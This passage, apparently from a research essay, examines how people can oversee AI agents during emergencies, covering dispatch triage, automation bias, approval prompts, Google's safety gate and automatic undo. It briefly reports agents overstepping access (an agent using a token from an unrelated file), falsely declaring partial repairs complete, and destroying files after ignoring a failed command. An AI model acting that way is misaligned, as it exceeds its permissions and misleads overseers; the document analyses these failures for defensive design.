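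Another approach leaves the model less to decide. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), a language model selects and works through the guidelines that nurses use on the telephone, where each answer leads to a set recommendation. On part of the test data, models that answered freely rated up to 50% of cases as more urgent than they were. With the guidelines, the share was at most 2%, and the system still missed few urgent cases. These figures come from the system's developers. Like the playbooks of Amazon's Kiro team, the approach works only if somebody has written guidelines that fit the case.

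### Plans for a whole disaster

A disaster agency might want an agent to coordinate many narrower tools. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on planning with 26 such tools, for jobs like predicting flood depth or assessing building damage. The models were given descriptions of the tools and asked for plans of one to nine steps. A plan passed only if it used the right tools in the right order and connected each output to the right input. The best model passed 73.4% of the 233 tasks.

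Results fell sharply for plans of more than two steps. Even a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete a nine-step plan only 39% of the time. The models often chose a tool that sounded right but did a different job, such as one that detects objects in fog when the problem was darkness. The test measures planning on paper, which is still far from sending crews into a flooded town. It includes no human results for comparison, and it gave the models no chance to see a tool fail and try another.

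### Little data on the worst days

Extreme events are rare, so developers have few to learn from. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but simulated people may not behave like real ones. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) notes that behaviour in disasters is hard to observe and hard to study ethically. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, used language models to simulate residents of Philadelphia during a heatwave in July 2024. The simulated residents changed their routines only 21% as much as the real ones did, or 46% as much when the researchers based them on survey data. On ordinary days, the survey-based simulation closely matched real life. An agent that had practised on such a simulation could therefore expect too few people to leave their homes in an evacuation.

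Disasters also break the connections that AI relies on. Google's alerts reach only phones with mobile data or Wi-Fi, and an agent that runs in a distant data centre is useless to a fire station that has lost its internet connection. A loss of communications can also make the data misleading. If a flood knocks out the phone masts in the worst-hit district, no calls will come from there, while hundreds may come from a neighbouring district with wet cellars. An agent that sends crews where the calls come from will send them to the wrong place, unless its designers have designed it to treat a sudden lack of calls as a warning sign.

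Even when phones work, the data covers some people better than others. More than 70% of phones in Türkiye ran Android, but people with other phones or no phone could not get Google's alert. Lee and colleagues warn that accents, distressed speech and background noise can make speech recognition less accurate. In the cardiac arrest system they reviewed, language barriers were a common factor in missed cases. Few of the studies fully report which groups and languages their data covers, so a call centre cannot tell in advance which callers a system will serve badly.

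### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes much of this work as high-risk. The category covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters or ambulances, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. It also covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways mostly come under separate EU rules. The Act's list does not mention public earthquake warnings, so a system like Google's may fall outside it, even though it reaches far more people than any dispatch centre.

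The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so a system like the one in New Orleans could probably comply if trained staff monitored it and could take over a call.

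These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those for emergency calls and infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices. Most of the duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

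The US has no equivalent law. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test, monitor and ensure human oversight of any AI that controls safety-critical functions in areas such as dams, power grids and emergency services. That covers agencies like FEMA but not the cities and counties that run most 911 centres. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, calls AI a "decision-support tool", which describes current use but does not forbid other uses. Neither Fasold nor two local computer scientists interviewed by Government Technology knew of any New Orleans policy on the matter. The city's 911 agency set its own limits and does not explicitly tell callers that they are talking to an AI.

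### Who decides whose safety comes first

Any system that ranks patients or sends out crews trades some people's safety against others', even if its designers didn't intend it to. The Swedish ambulance tool combined four predictions into one risk score, in which an abnormal first examination counted four times as much as admission to hospital or death within 30 days. The researchers chose these weights for a good statistical reason, to make the score behave like a standard medical score, but the weights still affect who waits for an ambulance.

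The choice of goal can matter even more than the weights. If a crew can rescue 12 people an hour in a city or 3 an hour in a mountain village, an agent that maximises rescues per hour will leave the village until last, however long the villagers have waited. A rule that nobody should wait more than a day would save fewer people in the first hours. More data cannot settle which rule is right. Yamin and colleagues similarly argue that no value of R is correct everywhere, because a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably choose different ones.

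These choices should belong to people whom the public can question and replace, such as elected officials and the medical directors they appoint. These people can set priorities in advance, publish them, and test whether the agent follows them, since they cannot make every choice during an emergency and would have no time to make any in an earthquake. The incident commander can handle cases the priorities don't cover. If opening a dam's gates would protect the dam but flood 50 homes, an agent can estimate the damage from opening them or keeping them closed, but a named official should give the order.

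Dispatchers arguably make such trade-offs by instinct already, and in the Swedish trial they did only slightly better than chance without the tool. A written rule would at least treat similar patients alike, and citizens could debate it openly. That is a good reason to use AI to apply priorities, but it does not justify letting a software company choose them.

The public also needs to find out when a system fails. USGS took 40 days to publish the causes of its false alarm. Google told the BBC in 2023 that its system had "performed well" in Türkiye, but its researchers didn't publish the details of the failure until July 2025. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that she was "really frustrated" by the delay. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked whether some countries might skip building their own warning systems because Google already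 runs one. A government that relies on a company's alerts should therefore require the company to report failures promptly.

Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision, and that dispatch centres record each AI recommendation, each override and each outcome. Without these records, a family whose ambulance came too late could not find out whether the model ranked the patient too low, the dispatcher overruled the model, or no ambulance was available.

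## Can people oversee an agent while an emergency is under way?

Google's incident agent waits for an engineer's approval before critical operations, Swedish dispatchers had the final say over which patient got an ambulance, and the EU's AI Act will require that people can stop a high-risk system. All three arrangements rely on a person being able to judge a machine's decision in the time available. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that people can do this, especially in the unusual cases where human judgement matters most.

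### The hardest work and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants may see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with computers, but still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tend to be the difficult tasks, and operators get less practice once computers take over routine control.

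An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth changes, while a beginner overshoots the target and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. When an agent wakes an engineer at 2 AM, the engineer has to get a similar feel for the system while customers wait. The agent's notes can speed this up, but they leave out whatever the agent missed.

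People cannot reliably oversee automation by watching it all the time. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. People also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster and weighs more factors than they can. Bainbridge suggested that computers whose decisions people must monitor should use methods, and work at a pace, that people can follow. An AI agent that did this would lose much of the speed that makes it useful in an emergency.

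Automation can also hide a problem until it is severe. Suppose an agent restarts a program whenever the program runs low on memory. Each restart clears the alarm, and nobody notices that the program needs restarting more often every day.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap. If a plant can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, because people are too slow. Manual control is realistic when the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. By that standard, a person can oversee an agent dealing with a slowly filling disk, but not one stopping an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds.

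Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Better on ordinary days, worse after a failure

Eighteen experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, compared different degrees of automation. In their pooled results, more automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34).

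The contrast was greater in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing or recommending an action, with correlations of +0.68 while it worked and −0.90 after it failed. A likely reason is that people think less about the situation when they don't have to choose an action themselves.

These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the analysis pooled only rankings of the results. Most of the participants were students, and not all six experiments measured performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the ranking method can support conclusions about the degree of automation.

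If the pattern holds for AI agents, L2 of Google's autonomy levels is less cautious than it looks. At L2, the agent chooses what to do as well as analyzing the problem, and a person only approves its plan. Engineers who mostly approve plans may be less able to take over when one fails.

### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Morey, Rayo and Woods of Ohio State University tested how AI advice changes people's judgement of medical emergencies. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and they describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient. The researchers compared four conditions:

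- no AI
- an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, as a percentage
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did well if they showed high concern for the patients who were emergencies and low concern for the others. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means roughly that they could no longer tell emergencies from other cases.

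The participants had the evidence they needed to catch the mistakes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, but the nurses got those cases wrong when they saw its prediction. Adding annotations to the prediction made little difference. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

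A rough calculation shows why this matters in emergencies. If a correct prediction improves performance by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges, the AI has to be right about 64% of the time to help on balance. In the earlier invented example, an agent fixed 84% of all incidents but only 53% of those that ordinary defences had not already stopped. Advice that was right 84% of the time would improve performance by about 33%, while advice that was right 53% of the time would worsen it by about 19%. These figures exaggerate both the benefit and the harm, because most predictions are neither as helpful nor as misleading as the extremes in the study.

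Most of the participants were undergraduates, and they judged patient records without being able to examine the patient or ask a colleague. The researchers also promote their own method of testing people and AI together, and are building software for it. Even so, the study had 462 participants, far more than most in this field, and its result supports the researchers' main recommendation to test how a team performs when its AI is wrong.

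People sometimes trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, but the experiment counted only cases in which people followed wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias more broadly, to include overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. It adds that the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

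### Thinner evidence on engineers and security analysts

Studies of software and security responders are smaller and less direct. *ARGUS* (2026), a test of an AI tool for diagnosing failures in computer clusters, included interviews with six on-call engineers at one industrial site. They said they verified each command the tool suggested before running it. That is encouraging, but the engineers were assessing their own organisation's tool and may have described their best habits. An engineer can also check that a command is harmless without noticing that the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

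*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts in a security operations centre who used an AI companion on alerts of their choice. The companion's reasoning influenced the analysts, so their verdicts were not an independent measure of its accuracy. A company that asks its engineers whether the agent was right would have the same problem. It needs some cases in which a reviewer works out the answer before seeing the agent's.

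People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current tools are much better, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The developers' mistake is still a reason to time incidents rather than rely on engineers' impressions.

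People may check a more capable agent less carefully. Harvard D3 describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more, while those with visibly flawed AI checked its claims and learned its weaknesses. If an agent has been right for six months, its reviewer may therefore be least attentive when it makes a mistake.

### Why an approval button can fail

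An approval request usually describes only the agent's next step. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a file of error messages while investigating a fault. Ten minutes later it asks to send "diagnostics.zip" to a trusted supplier. The request looks routine, and nothing in it shows that the zip file contains customer records.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help people catch such cases. Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests from an agent doing office work, and each saw one of four kinds of prompt.

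| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

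More information clearly helped. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helped more than giving a plain log. The adjusted difference was a 7.9-point improvement, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening.

Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 proposals are good and 20 are bad. If they all go ahead, 80% of the actions are good. At these rates, approval with the short description would raise that to 87%, and approval with the fullest prompt would raise it to 93%. Even 93% is just short of the 94% needed in the earlier example, where the outage was cheap and the action could do $500,000 of damage.

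Reviewers may also do worse in practice than they did in the experiment. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An engineer whose agent makes one bad proposal in 50 has much less reason to stay alert.

Time is an even bigger problem in a large outage. If several agents together send 200 requests an hour, one person needs 54 minutes to read an hour's requests as short descriptions and 111 minutes to read them as the fullest prompts. The reviewer can keep up only by reading the short descriptions, and people who used those approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

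People who get too many approval prompts often stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents harming users' files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent has earned trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

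Deciding in advance what an agent may do could reduce the number of prompts, but only if people choose to allow or forbid actions instead of asking to be consulted each time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately let through about 40% of the seven. Others first wrote a rule for each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and let through about 60%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they usually said yes.

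Hossain and colleagues also had software track where each file's contents came from and block actions that broke the user's rules or lacked complete evidence. In a simulated test with one agent, this reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. Unlike a person working at 3 AM, the software doesn't get tired, but it can enforce only rules that somebody has written down.

### What a reviewer needs to see

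A useful approval prompt would show the restriction the agent has to respect, the exact command, and the combined effect of that command and the earlier steps, as Hossain and colleagues propose. They also want each claim linked to its evidence and missing evidence marked as missing. The details should come from the system's own records, because an agent's summary may leave out its own mistake. If the command changes after approval, the reviewer should have to approve it again.

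During an outage, the reviewer also needs to know what happens if the agent is wrong. "Drain site A?" omits this. A better request would read: "Errors at site A began two minutes after release 418. Draining the site would move 30% of all traffic to sites with room for 22%. Release 418 will reach site B in half an hour. Reversing the drain would take five minutes. I have not checked for network faults." An engineer can see within seconds that draining would overload the other sites and that stopping the release is probably the better choice. A dry run of the kind Google requires from its tools could supply the capacity figures.

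The prompt should also name the explanations the agent rejected. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how language models diagnose cloud failures, found that the models sometimes fixate early on one cause. In its example, a model blames high memory use and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts. A reviewer who sees only the evidence for the memory theory is unlikely to notice that the model overlooked other causes.

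What an agent tells the people overseeing it during an emergency has to be short. In Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, incident response specialist Beth Adele Long says in an interview that judging an AI's "wall of text" takes much more effort than judging a colleague's brief remark. Engineers know which colleagues are usually right and which are merely confident, but they have no such instinct for an agent.

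The nursing study suggests that good evidence may not be enough if a bold recommendation appears beside it. One possible remedy is to show the engineer the evidence and ask for a choice before revealing the agent's recommendation. None of these experiments tested that for incident response. It would also take extra time, so it makes most sense for actions that could do great damage.

### Should the agent answer first?

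Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer every alarm and page a person only when they cannot solve the problem. He points out that many pages do not need a person. For example, an engineer might leave dinner to check four dashboards, only to decide that nothing much is wrong. Teams also set their alarm thresholds high to spare people, so they ignore weak signals, such as a slightly longer queue than usual, all of which an agent could investigate. Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

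Hochstein wrote his warning about runaway repairs partly in reply to Tane. He doubts that an agent facing a problem beyond its abilities will stop and call someone before making the problem worse and stranger. He also expects better models to behave in more complex ways, so they may not be easier to predict.

Who is right depends on whether an agent can tell when it is stuck, and the test results mostly support Hochstein. The *Incident-Arena* agents that declared a partial repair complete would not have paged anybody. But some agents are much more likely than others to stop and ask, as Ji and colleagues found in tests with vague instructions.

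Practice at companies gives Tane more support. Google's AI Operator already works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using Claude as the first responder when the company's system for building and testing software fails. In one case, a colleague reported at 10 PM that about 44 tests were not running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning. A broken test system delays developers but does not cut off customers, so it is a sensible place to start using agents. Neither company has published how often its agent failed to recognise that it needed help. Nobody has yet documented the incident that Hochstein predicts.

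Tane's plan also depends on approval. His agents would write many of their fixes as proposed code changes, and the engineer's job would be "to say yes or no". That is safer than letting the agents change production directly, but it has all the weaknesses of an approval button. He suggests giving an agent the alarm that everybody ignores and counting, over two weeks, how often engineers noticed something the agent missed. This trial would show whether the agent can handle that alarm, but almost nothing about how it behaves in an emergency.

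Checks that take few resources can still use up human attention. If an agent examines 5,000 weak signals a day and needlessly pages someone for 0.5% of them, the team gets 25 extra pages a day. Tane's approach works only if the agent is very good at closing false alarms. Closing a real alarm by mistake would delay the response.

Tane is right about investigation, where a wrong answer does little harm if a person can still check it. For serious alarms, the agent and the person should start at the same time. In the earlier break-even example, a failed attempt delayed the person by 20 minutes. If paging the person at the start cut that delay to 5 minutes, the success rate needed to justify trying a harmless action would fall from 36% to about 13%. People would be woken more often, so a team would want to do this only when an outage would do a lot of damage. The team also has to decide in advance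 who may change the system, or the person and the agent could work against each other, as the two crews at Überlingen did.

### Losing skills, and practising them

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of Google's systems. They want reliability engineers to design safety limits, check the data that agents learn from and govern the agents' behaviour instead.

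This is reasonable for skills that nobody will need again, such as remembering the exact command that drains a site. It is less convincing for diagnosis, because people still handle new and complex situations at L3 in Google's scheme. Google also relies on experts to verify the answers it tests its agents against, and engineers who no longer investigate incidents will find it harder to tell whether a plausible answer is correct.

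Sylvain Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that AI will shorten the average incident but lengthen the complex ones, because engineers will know their systems less well. His concern is plausible because engineers would get much less practice. Suppose each engineer on a team handles 25 incidents a year. If an agent resolves 84% of them, each engineer is left with four, which are likely to be among the hardest. New engineers would suffer most, because they would never have learned on the easy ones.

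There is some measured evidence of skill loss in medicine. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy, doctors who had become used to AI assistance found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The study compared periods before and after the AI was introduced, so other changes may explain part of the decline. For software, Scientific American quotes Crowston, who studies how programmers learn with AI, as saying that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own. According to a working paper described in Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, the danger is greatest when AI is generally reliable but inconsistent. The agents in current repair tests fit that description.

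Kalache's remedy is regular simulation. US airline captains must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, which includes emergencies that many will never meet in flight. Modern turbine engines, for example, shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours. Kalache's employer, Rootly, works with a company that sells incident simulations, and he cites no measurement of how much they improve a real response. Training also doesn't guarantee a correct response. Airline pilots train for engine failures, but Kalache describes how the crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

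Drills still cost little compared with a long outage. A monthly drill would give each engineer in the example 12 practice incidents a year on top of the four real ones. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so drills should teach general ways of investigating as well as fixed responses. An agent's explanations can help, but she argued that people learn this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

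Some drills should include an agent that confidently gives the wrong diagnosis, and others should have engineers take over halfway through a failed repair or work without an agent. Mistakes should be planted only in drills, not in production, because, as Bainbridge noted, operators stop trusting a system that fails too often. If each drill takes two hours, the eight engineers together spend 192 hours a year on drills, and a company should subtract those hours from the time it expects its agent to save.

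## Which limits make an agent's emergency actions safer?

Approval catches only some of an agent's mistakes, so technical limits have to stop or contain the rest. The strictest limit is to give the agent read-only access to everything.

### Read-only access

The incident specialist Beth Adele Long prefers to give agents read-only access during incidents, she said in answers to questions at Incident Fest 2026, which Salter published in part. She considered an exception for trivial cases but decided against it, because any access "that's powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous". Incidents are already confusing, she adds, without engineers having to undo a bizarre change that an agent made at high speed. She would rather have agents help responders explain what the system is doing. They could also help the incident commander work out whom to page and who has worked long enough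 to need a break.

Limiting an agent to read-only access gives up some speed, but an organisation can still get faster diagnosis without letting the agent change anything. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, describes two AI systems that speed up diagnosis in production. KRCA cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months, and XiHe cut the time to find the cause by 25.8% across more than 3,000 incidents.

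Read-only access gives up the time an agent could save by acting before a well-informed person does. In the earlier example, a person with good dashboards fixed the outage in 22 minutes. An agent needed 5, but a failed attempt delayed the person by 20, for a total of 42. If the action is harmless and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, letting it act first gives an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 42, or 19.8 minutes, so read-only access adds about two minutes per outage. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the average falls to 8.7 minutes and read-only access adds about 13. Long's rule therefore causes little delay when the agent is unproven, but much more when it is very good.

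Her claim that useful access is dangerous is also too general, because moving a tenth of a site's traffic for ten minutes can be useful and engineers can easily reverse it. Papapanagiotou (2025) proposed a middle position in slides for SREcon, a reliability engineering conference. Agents would have read-only access by default, and any change would require a dry run and a stated reason.

### Google's safety gate

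Google's AI Operator cannot directly run commands on live systems. It sends each request to a safety gate, which Google keeps separate from the AI model so the limits stay the same when the model changes.

The gate first limits the agent to a list of permitted tools, such as tools for draining traffic from a site or adding capacity, and filters the list to suit the situation. If the agent instead had a single tool that ran any command it wrote, safety would depend on "the model choosing correctly every time", according to DZone, a website for software developers.

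When the agent chooses a tool, the gate fills in the details of the request to make an exact plan. It then does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for ongoing actions that might conflict. Before a drain, it also checks that the remaining sites have enough capacity and that Google is not draining too many sites at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply the same rules to people, on the principle that no tool should be able to take down production by itself, whoever is using it.

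The gate also estimates the current risk based on releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day, and how much of its permitted downtime the service has already used. If the risk is too high or production looks abnormal, the gate requires an engineer to approve the request.

After the action, the gate keeps checking whether it worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval across the whole company. Knight Capital had no such button in 2012. But pausing isn't always safe. If an agent is moving traffic to a site and adding machines there to handle it, a pause between the two steps could leave the site overloaded, so each plan needs points where it is safe to stop.

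A gate doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and Amazon's Kiro had all the permissions of the engineer using it. Google gives each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, and grants permissions only when a task needs them. The separate identity also lets investigators tell whether a person or an agent made a change.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how many harmful actions the gate has stopped or how many useful ones it has blocked. The design addresses many of the failures in earlier automation, but there is no public measurement of how well it works.

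### Three sites with room for 100

An example shows why the capacity check matters. Suppose a service runs at three sites, A, B and C, each of which can handle 100 units of traffic. On a quiet afternoon each carries 60. Site A starts returning errors, so an agent moves its traffic to B and C. They now carry 90 each, and users stop seeing errors.

In the evening each site carries 80. If the agent drains A, the load on B and C rises to 120 each. Both fail, and a fault at one site becomes an outage at all three. The symptoms, the diagnosis and the command are the same as in the afternoon, so an agent that has learned from the afternoon's success could easily cause this outage.

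The gate can prevent this by checking whether the remaining sites have enough capacity. Two sites can carry at most 200 units, so draining the third is safe only while the average load is below about 67 per site. At 80 per site, the gate could instead offer to move only 20 units away from A. That would put 90 on each of the other sites and give a quarter of A's users a working service while an engineer looks for another way to help the rest.

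Checking capacity separately for each request is not enough. Suppose each site carries 40 late at night. One agent wants to drain site A because of errors, while another wants to drain site B for maintenance. Either drain alone would leave 60 on each remaining site, but both together would put 120 on site C, so the gate also has to check for concurrent actions.

### Automatic undo

A gate can only predict what an action will do. Stratus, one of the agents in the tests by Clark and colleagues, also measures the result and reverses failed attempts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, give the agent one main safety rule, which is that it must not leave the system worse than it found it. They define worse with a severity score:

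**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

Stratus records the system's state before each attempt, then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise a separate program undoes them, starting with the most recent.

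In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo program brings it back to 15. Stratus compares severity only at the start and end of an attempt, so it can try repairs that make things worse before they get better. But the rule does not protect users during the attempt, and they experience the higher severity even if Stratus later reverses everything.

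Undoing failed attempts made a large difference in tests. Running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Stratus had 13 mitigation problems from a test called AIOpsLab:

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 1.2 minutes |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 | 20.4 minutes |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 | 13.5 minutes |

The best competing agent solved six. Retrying without undo barely helped, probably because each failed attempt left damage that made the next one harder. Stratus also solved 9 of 18 problems in ITBench, but that result is weaker evidence because eight of them had the restart loophole.

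Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate. Today's models would probably solve more of them on the first attempt, so the ability to undo would help less. 13.5 minutes is also long enough to matter, which is another reason to page a person at the start.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that an emergency can break. Stratus assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. It can enforce this among its own agents, but during an outage engineers and other automation make changes too. Suppose Stratus increases a service from four copies to six, and an engineer then raises it to ten. If Stratus then decides its attempt has failed and restores the earlier state, the service drops back to four copies during the outage. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes requiring agents to lock a shared resource before changing it, and giving urgent tasks the lock first. That would help only if the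 engineers used the same locks.

Stratus also relies on undo restoring the earlier state exactly. To make this more likely, it blocks any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A similar substitution would have saved PocketOS's database. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice and that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

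The severity score can also fail to reflect damage. If the rules let the agent clear a backlog by deleting the waiting messages, the score would fall and the deletion would stand.

### What undo cannot reach

Some of an agent's actions have effects outside the system it can restore. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out that nobody can unsend an email once the recipient has read it, and that deleted data may be gone for good if there was no backup. A mistaken stock trade is also hard to undo, because the other party now owns the shares. Physical effects are often the hardest to reverse. A dispatcher can redirect an ambulance sent to the wrong street, but can't recover the ten minutes the patient lost waiting for it.

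An agent may also be unable to undo its own mistake because it has not correctly tracked what it did. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the missing folder.

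Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not rely on the agent that made the mistake. Organisations can prepare by keeping logs that record each operation before it happens, old versions of data, and backups that the agent can read but not change. Stratus's undo program follows the same principle by working mechanically through a list of recorded actions. Its developers are considering letting a language model choose which actions to undo. That could preserve useful changes, but recovery would again depend on a model's judgement.

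Rollbacks can also undo important fixes, and this risk grows as companies release more code. Suppose a company has made 40 changes since the last version it knows worked. One caused the outage, and another closed a security hole. Returning to the old version ends the outage but reopens the hole. Google expects this to happen more often as AI writes more of its code.

Google recommends building switches into software so that engineers can turn off one faulty feature without undoing the rest of the release. It also wants AI to write quick fixes and release them without a rollback. The switch is the better choice for an agent acting alone, because engineers can test it in advance. A new fix may be correct, but it has not yet run in production.

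### Granting authority in advance

Organisations have to settle an agent's permissions before an outage, because nobody has time to debate them during one. Google at first requires a human to approve every change an agent makes. It lets the agent act alone only in specific situations, and only after the agent has consistently succeeded on incidents where experts have verified the right answer.

An agent's permission to take an action has to rest on its record with that kind of action. Restarting crashed programs 500 times without a mistake is very little evidence that an agent can drain a site of traffic. A useful permission names both the action and the type of incident. One might read, "When errors at one site begin within ten minutes of a release, the agent may move up to a quarter of that site's traffic, once, if every other site stays below 90% of capacity."

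The more damage a mistake could do, the longer the record an agent needs. In the earlier break-even table, a harmless action needed a success rate of 36%, while an action that could do $500,000 of damage in a low-cost outage needed 94%. If incidents of one type are similar and independent, three successes in a row are enough to be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is above 36%, but it takes 49 in a row to be as confident that it is above 94%. A company that has two such incidents a month would need about two years to collect 49, and it would probably replace the agent's model several times in that period.

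An agent can earn authority quickly for mild actions in common incidents, but may never earn it for dangerous actions in rare ones. Simulated incidents could add to its track record, although agents may do worse in a real outage than in a simulation.

Published records offer little help. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that an agent called DualLane had been in use for over a year, with 7.1% "agent-induced errors". If that means 7.1% of its actions, and each error could do $500,000 of damage, DualLane would narrowly miss the 94% threshold even if it never failed in any other way. DualLane's figures come from its own operator, as do Google's and Amazon's, and the review found no common test for comparing such results.

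Organisations should be quicker to withdraw authority than to grant it. Suppose a company returns an agent to human approval after two failures in its last ten attempts. An agent whose true success rate is 94% would have at least two failures in ten attempts about 12% of the time, so the company would sometimes demote an agent that was good enough. That mistake would slow the response somewhat, but leaving a failing agent in charge could cost another $500,000. A new model, a new tool or a major change to the system should also suspend the agent's authority until it has passed its tests again.

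Google intends its Red Button partly for "catastrophic, complex outages", in which engineers may want to withdraw every agent's permission to act alone. This makes sense if agents are adding to the confusion, but the same command would also stop an agent that was successfully containing part of the damage. Engineers therefore need to be able to stop some actions and leave others running.

### When the emergency disables the safeguards

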